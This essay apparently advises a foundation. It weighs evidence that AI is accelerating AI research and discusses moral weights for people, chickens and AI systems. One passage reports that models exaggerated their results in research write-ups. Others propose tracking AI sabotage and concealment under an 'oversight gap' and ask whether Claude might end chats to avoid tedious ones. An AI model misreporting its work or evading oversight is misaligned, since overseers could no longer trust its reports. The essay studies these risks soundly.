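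METR's main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and other assumptions that fit the data about equally well gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

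The range is wide because a benchmark ranks models much better than it measures the distance between them. A thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can show which days were warmer, but not whether the weather warmed faster this week than last. To say that the pace of AI progress has doubled, METR has to assume that a ten-point gain means the same thing at the top of the index as in the middle.

The result also depends on which models METR counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic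 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, so part of the doubling may be Anthropic catching up.

The comparison period also matters. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had already accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, when developers were starting to rely on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after that acceleration. If Anthropic followed the industry's trend, it is now progressing about 3.6 times as fast as in early 2024. But AI could do very little research in 2024, so that year's acceleration came mostly from changes in how developers trained models. A similar change in late 2025 could have produced much of the second acceleration.

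Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to read it, so seeing it would not have settled everything. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. That would be an easy request for the foundation to back, since members of Congress could read the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

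METR's findings changed some informed people's minds, which suggests the research was worth doing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one well-known forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks the others should have believed what the companies' staff were already telling them.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

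A doubling caused by hiring has very different implications from one caused by AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause. It judged that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

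Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. The computing power that METR ruled out is what Anthropic uses to train its models. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if AI produces more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

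$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, human or AI, and $C$ is computing power for experiments. If both grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the gain. On a rough calculation, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips mainly from Anthropic's incentives, so this is a reason to doubt the 80% but not a competing measurement. The dispute is also partly about what to count. Anthropic might never have assigned those chips to experiments if AI hadn't produced the experiments, so an estimate of what AI has changed should credit AI with them. Most takeoff models, however, are about whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, so they should use the lower share, which leaves out the extra chips.

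Cotra estimates how much AI must be multiplying researchers' labor if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a software speedup of 2 to 3 times. She assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the gain in labor must be roughly the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her final estimate is about 10 times.

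That number is sensitive to Tadepalli's objection. In his model, making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much research labor if nobody adds chips for experiments. If Anthropic had also doubled those chips beyond their old growth trend, 3 times as much labor would be enough.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher doing the same mix of work as before could be 12 times faster only if AI removed about 92% of the hours. More plausibly, people now run many small experiments that they would once have skipped, and count each as saving the time it would have taken without AI. Those experiments were not worth doing before, so the real gain is much smaller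 than 12 times.

### What trials with developers found

METR has direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, with AI tools allowed on only some of the tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a 2025 talk on the trial, METR's Joel Becker contrasts this result with rapid gains on benchmarks over the same period.

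The tools were from early 2025, so the result is not a good measure of AI in late 2026. When METR (2026) tried again with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but the method was already becoming unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. For example, if AI halved the time needed for a third of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, a trial in which developers withheld that entire third would find no effect, even though AI was saving them a sixth of their time.

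METR concluded that its new estimate was probably too low, though not by a huge amount, since only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be affected. The problem will grow as developers come to depend on AI. Randomized trials are the best way to measure AI's causal effect, but they become harder to run as that effect grows. Researchers could get around this by comparing newer models with older ones, so that nobody has to work without AI.

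Companies can instead count output, such as merged code, but output is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times. If the two figures are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, but nobody at METR or Anthropic thinks research sped up that much.

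OpenAI published a more useful measure in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimated how long a person would take to do the research tasks that staff had handed to AI agents. Agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The main strength of these figures is that they come from real work at a company. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, and probably try harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate may understate progress.

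### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI ability. METR gives a model many tasks that people have also done, mostly in software, and estimates how long the tasks that the model completes half the time take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the horizon doubled every four months on the original plot.

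AI time horizons can double at a steady rate without AI ability rising at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that longer tasks become harder for AI at a constant rate. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolated from the early, easier range would have misjudged how fast AI was improving.

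Time horizons also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon Naam extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was also growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than he had extrapolated.

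Naam's ratios depend on a conversion from one index to another, and benchmark tasks come with clear instructions that office work lacks, so a large gap is unsurprising. The gap's growth is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that forecasters who extend the benchmark trend will expect full automation of research too soon. The growing gap doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns a change in the rate of progress on well-specified tasks and does not depend on the length of office tasks AI can finish.

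### Can AI choose what to research?

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Researchers also have to choose problems and interpret results, and takeoff models that assume full automation assume AI can do both.

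In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. They found that AI's abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging the results takes experts' time, so METR can't run thousands of these tests, as it can with coding tests.

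Tests from October 2026 seem to disagree about how good AI is at research judgment. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts, the model got 2.3 times as much out of the same computing power. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would put the models of that month at less than a third of the experts' level.

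In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI instead asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

The two results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem and measured how cheaply a model could solve it, while Epoch AI's test required the model to come up with an idea that few people would have had. The two studies also tested different models. For takeoff speed, *TasteVal* probably matters more than its small size suggests, because choosing experiments well is how extra labor could make up for a fixed supply of chips. The economists who used company budgets to estimate how easily labor can substitute for chips got answers ranging from easily to not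 at all.

Tests like Epoch AI's also go out of date. Newer models already knew the human method, so their better scores show little about whether they could have invented it. Repeating the test requires a new discovery that is important enough to be worth matching and too recent to be in the training data.

### Smaller training runs and the returns to research

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This disclosure affects every outside estimate of software progress. SB 1047's original definition covered only models above 10^26 operations, so it would have excluded most of the year's Claude models.

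Outsiders estimate software progress by asking how much less computing power a new model needs to match an older one. If they overestimate how much computing power a model used, they credit chips with gains that came from software. A constant error wouldn't affect $r$, the returns to software research, because $r$ depends on growth rates, but an error that grew over time would. Suppose outsiders believed that computing power for training grew fourfold a year and software improved tenfold, when computing power had only doubled. Software must then have improved twentyfold to produce the same total gain. With the other inputs to the earlier calculation unchanged, $r$ would rise from 2.0 to 2.6, or from 0.7 to 0.9 if the supply of chips is fixed.

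However, Anthropic may have run experiments on the chips it did not use for training. If so, outsiders have also underestimated research input, the other half of the ratio. If computing power for research grew about 7-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, $r$ would fall back to 1.8, or 0.6 with fixed chips, slightly lower than before Kaplan's disclosure. The disclosure therefore makes existing estimates less reliable but does not show whether they are too high or too low. It also covers only Anthropic's models, so estimates for OpenAI or Google could be accurate.

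Kaplan's other claim, that better algorithms have dominated recent progress, has a clearer effect. If software used to supply 80% of the gains, it needs to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra's method implies that this would take about 5 times as much research labor, before she adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. That is easier to believe than 10 times as much. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to expect a limit on what labor can do alone.

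### What companies could report

METR's assessment was a single visit to one company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track such data continually, and propose fourteen metrics. These are the ones most relevant to takeoff speed:

| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast software is improving | Outsiders don't know how much companies used |
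| Teams of people, AI and both on the same research tasks | Whether people still add anything | Participants' skill differs from one trial to the next |
| Share of computing power spent on each activity | Whether AI does more of the company's internal work | Staff have to classify each use consistently |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing staff | The share also rises when chips become more expensive |
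| How researchers spend their hours | Which tasks people have stopped doing | Staff may object to tracking software |
| Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Whether companies need fewer people | A company may cut staff for other reasons |

Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation reliably, and recommend reading several together. For example, computing power could rise as a share of spending because chips cost more. But if researchers also spent far fewer hours on coding and headcount fell, automation would be the more likely explanation.

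Most of the other metrics are about oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check, or narrow it by doing some of the checking. A company could track the gap by recording how often AI-written work has defects and how often AI systems try to sabotage or conceal something. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other AI research. Safety research may lag because its success is harder to measure. These figures would matter to the foundation even if it already knew the takeoff speed, since a year of fast progress is more dangerous if nobody is checking the work.

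Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals made public. But growth in an industry total can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Regulators would need each company's figures to tell this effect from an acceleration within companies.

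Outsiders can collect some evidence without any company's help. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. Discoveries are a more direct measure of research progress than lines of code, but their number may also rise because more people are looking.

### What would count as evidence of an explosion

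A January 2026 forum post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, lists in advance the evidence that would make its author expect AI progress to accelerate through software alone, and rates how strong that evidence would be. The strongest would be progress that kept accelerating after chip supplies stopped growing quickly, a good randomized trial that separated the effects of labor and computing power, or important algorithms from people with very few chips, such as academics. Productivity gains from AI coding tools count as weak evidence, because the author expects automated researchers to be limited by their ability to choose good research rather than by their coding ability.

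By December, most of the available evidence was of the kinds that list treated as weak. Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains, and METR found faster progress, but chip supplies were still growing and nobody had run the trial. *TasteVal* is stronger evidence than the author anticipated in the list, because it measured the ability the author expected to be scarce. The author expected some evidence within a year and "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030", and noted that existing transparency laws mostly don't require companies to disclose it.

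A commenter on the post objected that this approach measures the wrong thing. An explosion may depend on some ability that people can hardly increase but AI systems could, such as developing theories for the equivalent of a thousand years without running experiments. Measurements of human researchers, or of AI helping them, would then show nothing about what happens once AI can increase that ability. If an advance in AI doesn't cause an explosion, people learn only that this advance was not enough, and the next one might be.

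The objection is right that such evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose someone thinks an explosion has a 50% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, is equally likely to start at each of ten successive levels of AI ability.

| Levels passed without an explosion | Chance that it will still happen | Chance that it starts at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 6% |
| 6 | 29% | 7% |
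| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Quiet years make an explosion less likely overall, but each new level is slightly more dangerous than the one before. A legislator would be wrong to relax after six uneventful levels, even though the skeptics would have been right about all of them.

The table assumes that nobody gets any warning. The post's author disagreed with the commenter about this, replying that early in a takeoff, AI systems will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. If the returns to that kind of labor are too low to start an acceleration, a takeoff is less likely to begin. Companies are also automating research gradually, so they should get some data from the middle of the process as well as the start.

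The author and the commenter are both partly right. METR's data fit the author's picture so far, since they mainly describe AI helping people do research. If the hidden ability the commenter describes exists, nobody can estimate its effect in advance, but METR's judgment tasks could help a company notice when it appears. No AI-designed evaluation is currently good enough for METR's staff to use. If most of these evaluations became useful within a few months, that would be a reason to stop trusting earlier trends.

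### Before and after full automation

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

In Davidson's account of the feedback loop, a more capable AI system supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable system. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of chips would stop labor from speeding up research much at all, but chips could still become the limit later. In Forethought's formula, a more negative $\rho$ means that a shortage of chips limits progress more severely. A 2.5-fold speed-up in software from labor alone would rule out any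 $\rho$ below about −0.76. If Tadepalli is right that labor alone managed only a 1.5-fold speed-up, that rules out only values below −1.7. Both results are compatible with a $\rho$ of −0.5, at which unlimited labor could speed up software at most fourfold. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work well only in ever larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if those runs stopped growing.

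*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasizes METR's report that it saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for the bottlenecks that Davidson has in mind.

Forecasters can extend the current trend to estimate when full automation will arrive. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate, based on its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it is automated by the end of that year. People at Anthropic would know best, but their estimate relies on models rating models' work, and the last tasks to be automated may be the ones AI does worst,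 such as choosing research directions. The projected date could easily be wrong by a year or two. The foundation would learn a lot from a repeat of METR's visit in the spring, particularly if METR asked the same questions and counted research chips separately.

Measurements taken now can't show how quickly good ideas will run out for AI systems much more capable than people, how far software can improve before it reaches a physical limit, or whether an ability nobody has seen will change the pace. People can argue about these questions from theory and the history of other technologies, and use a model to find which matters most. Measurement could still make settling them less urgent for some decisions. If AI has already doubled the pace of AI research and may largely automate it within two or three years, relying on a state law that takes as long to pass as California's did is risky, whether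 or not an intelligence explosion follows.

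## Moral weights: what fieldwork can and cannot tell us

Even if the foundation knew how long it had before a takeoff, it would still have to decide whose welfare its projects should serve. Bailey objects to SB 1047 on the grounds that if AI is delayed, people will die whom new medicines would have saved. This objection is strongest for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Someone who counts future generations equally may accept a long delay in return for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. The weight the foundation gives animals matters because companies may use AI to run farms. The weight it gives AI systems also matters, because a developer can run millions of copies of one model, and even a tiny weight on each could add up to a lot.

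Suppose the foundation can afford only one of two projects. One would help a state enforce safety testing, and the foundation expects it to save 1,000 years of healthy human life. The other would persuade companies that sell AI software for poultry farms to build in welfare standards, which would improve the lives of 100,000 chickens for a year. Say the standards would move each chicken a quarter of the way from the worst life a chicken can have to a neutral one. If $w$ is the weight of a chicken's welfare relative to a person's, the poultry project is worth

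$$100{,}000 \times 0.25 \times w = 25{,}000\,w$$

years of healthy human life. At a weight of 0.1 it is worth 2,500 and beats safety testing. At 0.01 it is worth 250 and loses. The ranking reverses at 0.04, so the foundation only needs to know which side of 0.04 the weight is on.

### The parts of a moral weight

A weight like this one combines questions of fact with a value judgement:

$$w = P(\text{sentient}) \times \text{welfare range} \times v$$

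$P(\text{sentient})$ is the probability that a chicken can feel anything. The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences a chicken can have, compared with a person's. Researchers can look for evidence on both by studying behavior and nervous systems, but they need analysis to turn their observations into numbers. The last term, $v$, is how much a unit of a chicken's welfare counts against an equal unit of a person's. People who think equal amounts of welfare matter equally set $v$ at 1, and people who think human welfare matters more set it lower. Observing chickens cannot show who is right, so they can only argue for their views.

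When the trade-off is between different benefits to people, such as a longer life or a higher income, researchers can also use surveys to ask people what they prefer and experiments to see what they choose. But someone still has to decide whose preferences to count, and what to do when those preferences seem mistaken.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has to compare programs that save lives with programs that raise incomes. Its unit of value is doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. Until 2019, staff members each proposed weights and GiveWell used the median. It paid the research organization IDinsight to ask people like those its charities serve how they value these outcomes. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews with about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya.

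IDinsight asked respondents to imagine a disease with a 20 in 1,000 chance of killing them over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the chance to 15 in 1,000. On average they would pay about $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing $204 by the 5 in 1,000 reduction in risk gives a value of about $40,800 for a young child's life. In another exercise, respondents chose between two programs for their community. For example, one saved six children and gave $1,000 to each of five families, and the other saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of ten families. The surveyors kept increasing the cash to see when people would switch to the program that saved fewer children.

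| Source of the weights | Averting the death of a child under 5 | Averting the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choice between programs | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's revised weights, 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell's weights for malaria deaths, 2020 | 117 | 83 |

Both methods gave higher values for saving lives than the staff had chosen, and both valued young children above older people, while the staff had done the opposite. The direction of these results is much more credible than their size. Only about 34% of respondents knew that 1 in 100 is a bigger risk than 2 in 1,000, fewer than would have got it right by guessing. IDinsight trained people in probability first and used only the answers of the 62% who showed a basic understanding. Those people still would not pay twice as much for a medicine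 that was twice as effective. In an early pilot, people would pay only about twice as much for a medicine 30 times as effective, so asking about the stronger medicine would have implied a value of life about 15 times lower than asking about the weaker one.

In the choice exercise, about 38% of respondents always chose to save more children, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers, and some said that life was sacred and could not be compared with money. These respondents account for much of the 318. Researchers can treat their answers as confusion, as a wish to look compassionate, or as a sincere moral view, and each reading gives a different weight.

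GiveWell raised its weight for a child's death from 47 to 100, well short of either survey figure, and said other arguments for valuing health had also influenced the change. The new weight had little effect on how it allocated money that year. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that adopting the survey's numbers in full would have substantially changed the ranking of GiveWell's top charities in favor of those that save young children. GiveWell (2020) then relied on the survey less directly, setting the relative weights of deaths at different ages from the views of about 70 large donors (60%), years of life lost (30%, partly as a stand-in for the survey) and one staff member's earlier weights (10%). It kept the average value of a life at 100.

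In 2025 IDinsight tried again in Kenya and India with better checks on understanding and several techniques meant to make hypothetical answers more honest. Its paper *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of these techniques made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of respondents still said that no amount of cash would outweigh one more child's life. When the choice was between cash and access to contraception for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to trade.

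Before this work began, GiveWell estimated a 15% chance that a full new survey, if it funded one, would move its ratio between saving a young child and doubling consumption by more than half (*IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, 2025). A change of that size could redirect a lot of money, because doubling the value of consumption might lift some income programs above GiveWell's funding threshold (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell's grant for the pilots and a literature review was $299,083. That is less than 0.1% of the money it directed to programs in 2024, which IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* puts at $397 million.

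### Estimating what animals can feel

Chickens can't answer surveys, so the research group Rethink Priorities tried to estimate their welfare ranges from their biology and behavior. It assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, which sets $v$ at 1. Its researchers reviewed the literature on 11 farmed species for about a hundred traits, such as learning from reward, parental care and signs of anxiety. If they found no evidence about a trait, they counted it as absent. They combined the traits in several models, ran thousands of simulations to reflect their uncertainty about which traits each species has, and multiplied the results by the probability that the species is sentient.

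| Animal | Middle estimate (human = 1) | 90% range | Neurons compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.005 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.002 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | About one-millionth |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | About one-millionth |

The foundation's poultry project is worth 8,300 years of healthy human life at the middle estimate of chickens' moral weight, more than eight times as much as safety testing, but about 50 years at the lowest estimate.

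The evidence changed some estimates, but the researchers' choices affected by how much. It raised the middle estimate of the probability of sentience from 82% to 90% for chickens and lowered it from 5% to 4% for silkworms. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy explains that the researchers compared each animal's traits with those that also occur in unconscious human processes, then shrank the result by raising it to the power of a quarter, which turns a ratio of 2 into 1.19. Duffy says that an exponent of a half, which would turn it into 1.41, would have been equally justified.

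The choice of models matters more. One model compares numbers of neurons, which puts a chicken at about 0.0024 and makes the poultry project worth only 61 years. Duffy found that including it as one of nine equally weighted models lowered the median estimate for chickens only from 0.368 to 0.327. A foundation that gave neuron counts more than half the weight would get a median of about 0.0024 and choose safety testing. If it used the mean instead, it would prefer the poultry project unless it gave neuron counts about 90% of the weight. Studying chickens can't settle whether to use the median or the mean either.

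Bob Fischer's *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, for Rethink Priorities, argues that dropping hedonism has a limited effect on welfare ranges. Its example is an imaginary man, Tortured Tim, who is in extreme pain but still has friends, knowledge and meaningful work. If his life is bad for him at that moment, those other goods can't outweigh the pain, so they can't increase his welfare range by more than half. Allowing for goods that torture would destroy, and for harms other than pain, raises the possible difference to about threefold. Fischer allows tenfold to be cautious. Cutting the chicken's weight to a third leaves the poultry project worth about 2,800 years, still well ahead, but cutting it to a tenth leaves it at 830, slightly behind.

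Tim's case shows how argument alone can limit a disagreement that had seemed unlimited. It depends on readers agreeing that a day of torture is worse for Tim than no day at all, and it doesn't address people who accept hedonism but think a chicken's pain matters less than an equal human pain. Some rankings would hold even with their discount. Fischer cites an old Open Philanthropy estimate that corporate campaigns for chickens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top global health charities if a year of a chicken's life counted the same as a year of a person's. On those figures, the chicken campaigns would do more good per dollar as long as a chicken's year counted for more than 0.0001 of a person's.

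The 0.332 is much less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects that the method scores traits as present or absent when many come in degrees, so that shrimp and bonobos both count as social. Fischer agreed, and replied that nobody should trust the models on their own. He added that correcting for understudied species would raise some estimates, while scoring traits by degree would lower others. He relies more on the presumption that animals' experiences are probably about as intense as ours unless evidence shows otherwise. Someone who starts from the opposite presumption can get much smaller numbers from the same hundred traits.

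### Letting Claude end a conversation

Even the probability that AI systems are sentient is guesswork, but companies already have to decide how to treat them. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end chats in rare cases of persistent abuse. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company developed the feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare. The company was "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, and presented the feature as a low-cost precaution in case it does.

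Anthropic could learn a good deal by acting about the downsides of letting Claude end conversations. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that users can't continue a chat once Claude has ended it, but can edit their earlier messages or start a new one at once. Claude is not supposed to end a chat when someone may be about to hurt themselves or others. By counting how often users complain, return or leave, Anthropic can check whether the downsides really are small. It can also see whether Claude ends only the chats it should, or uses the feature to avoid tedious or controversial ones. Anthropic can learn from public reaction too, since people may support AI welfare in a poll but resent it when a chatbot closes their conversation.

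None of this is much evidence about whether Claude can suffer. Anthropic had seen what it called apparent distress when users kept making harmful requests. But a model trained on huge amounts of human writing, and then trained to refuse harmful requests, would probably behave that way whether or not it felt anything. If Claude would end 95% of abusive chats whether or not it is sentient, watching it do so doesn't change the probability that it is, just as the pilot bill left the long-run question at 50%.

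Anthropic didn't need to know whether its models are sentient before letting them end abusive chats. Suppose ending such a chat would reduce the user's welfare by one unit and spare a sentient model a loss of 50. The feature is then worth having if the model has more than a 2% chance of being sentient. Using the feature can improve the estimate of the user's loss, but not of the model's benefit or the chance that it is sentient. Ending a chat might not even be good for a sentient model, which might prefer giving a different reply to giving none.

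The 2% has to come from theory. Rethink Priorities has built an early Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. Researchers can't simply reuse the method they applied to animals, because a chicken that guards an injured leg evolved under pressures like those that gave people pain, whereas a language model can describe pain because people wrote about it. Evidence about how a model works internally may be more useful than evidence from its behavior, but people with different theories will disagree about which internal features count.

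### Preferences and what matters

Finding out what people prefer does not settle what anyone ought to value. GiveWell acknowledges that how far to defer to the respondents in its own survey depends partly on whether well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and partly on whether one shares the moral reasoning behind their answers, such as the belief that life is sacred. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* says that more work "won't resolve what are ultimately ethical judgments".

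When GiveWell set its 2020 moral weights, it had preferences from staff, donors and poor people in Africa, and they disagreed. It gave donors' answers the most weight, mainly because its staff found them the most plausible. That may have been sensible, since in the African survey seven- and eight-year-olds were valued far above six- and nine-year-olds for no apparent reason. But GiveWell still used its own moral judgement to choose among the preferences it had collected.

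The best reply is that people revise their moral judgements by making decisions, seeing the results and talking to those affected. IDinsight comes close to this when it says funders should treat moral weights as an "ongoing democratic practice" and not as something to measure once. GiveWell's experience gives the reply some support. Its staff had thought poor families might prefer to save adults, who earn money and care for others. Respondents instead stressed what a child could still become, and GiveWell stopped ranking adults above children. Because respondents gave a reason as well as a preference, staff could consider whether the reason was a good one.

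This is a strong case for contact as a source of facts and arguments, but the changes of mind it produces are not always improvements. Farmers spend more time with chickens than almost anyone, and many of them accept cages that volunteers at animal sanctuaries find intolerable. More contact won't necessarily make the two groups agree, so someone has to judge which has drawn the right conclusion.

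For trade-offs among people alive now, the foundation could still use the approach. Before it backs a law that might delay medical uses of AI, it could bring together patients waiting for treatments and people worried about catastrophe, give them time and good information, and listen to their reasons. IDinsight recommends this kind of group deliberation because its respondents struggled to answer such questions alone and on the spot. Future generations and animals such as chickens can't take part. An AI system could, but its developer's training shapes what it says about its own welfare, so its testimony would be much weaker evidence than a patient's.

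## Whether an intervention helps or harms in the long run

After deciding whose welfare counts, the foundation still has to work out whether a project will raise or lower that welfare over decades and centuries. Early public warnings about advanced AI show how hard this can be, even in hindsight. Years before ChatGPT, a few researchers and writers began to argue that AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. Their warnings drew people and money into safety research. But the warnings may also have encouraged ambitious readers to found competing AI companies, by persuading them that such systems were possible and enormously valuable. Later models also learned from stories about AI systems turning on their makers, which may have made such behavior more likely.

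We can count the safety researchers and companies that emerged after warnings about AI risk. To know whether the warnings did good overall, we would need to know whether they did more to advance safety or capabilities, which also depends on events that have not happened yet. If making AI more capable is easier than making it safe, and more people want to work on capabilities, the harm could easily exceed the benefit.

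### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind from a serious one in *Cluelessness* (2016).

In Greaves's harmless case, someone stops to help an old woman across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does is then a consequence of stopping to help. The number of people whose identity changes grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade. They don't reliably cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 80 times the size of one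 effect. Greaves thinks the difference between two children's lives would be enough to outweigh the benefit of helping the woman cross.

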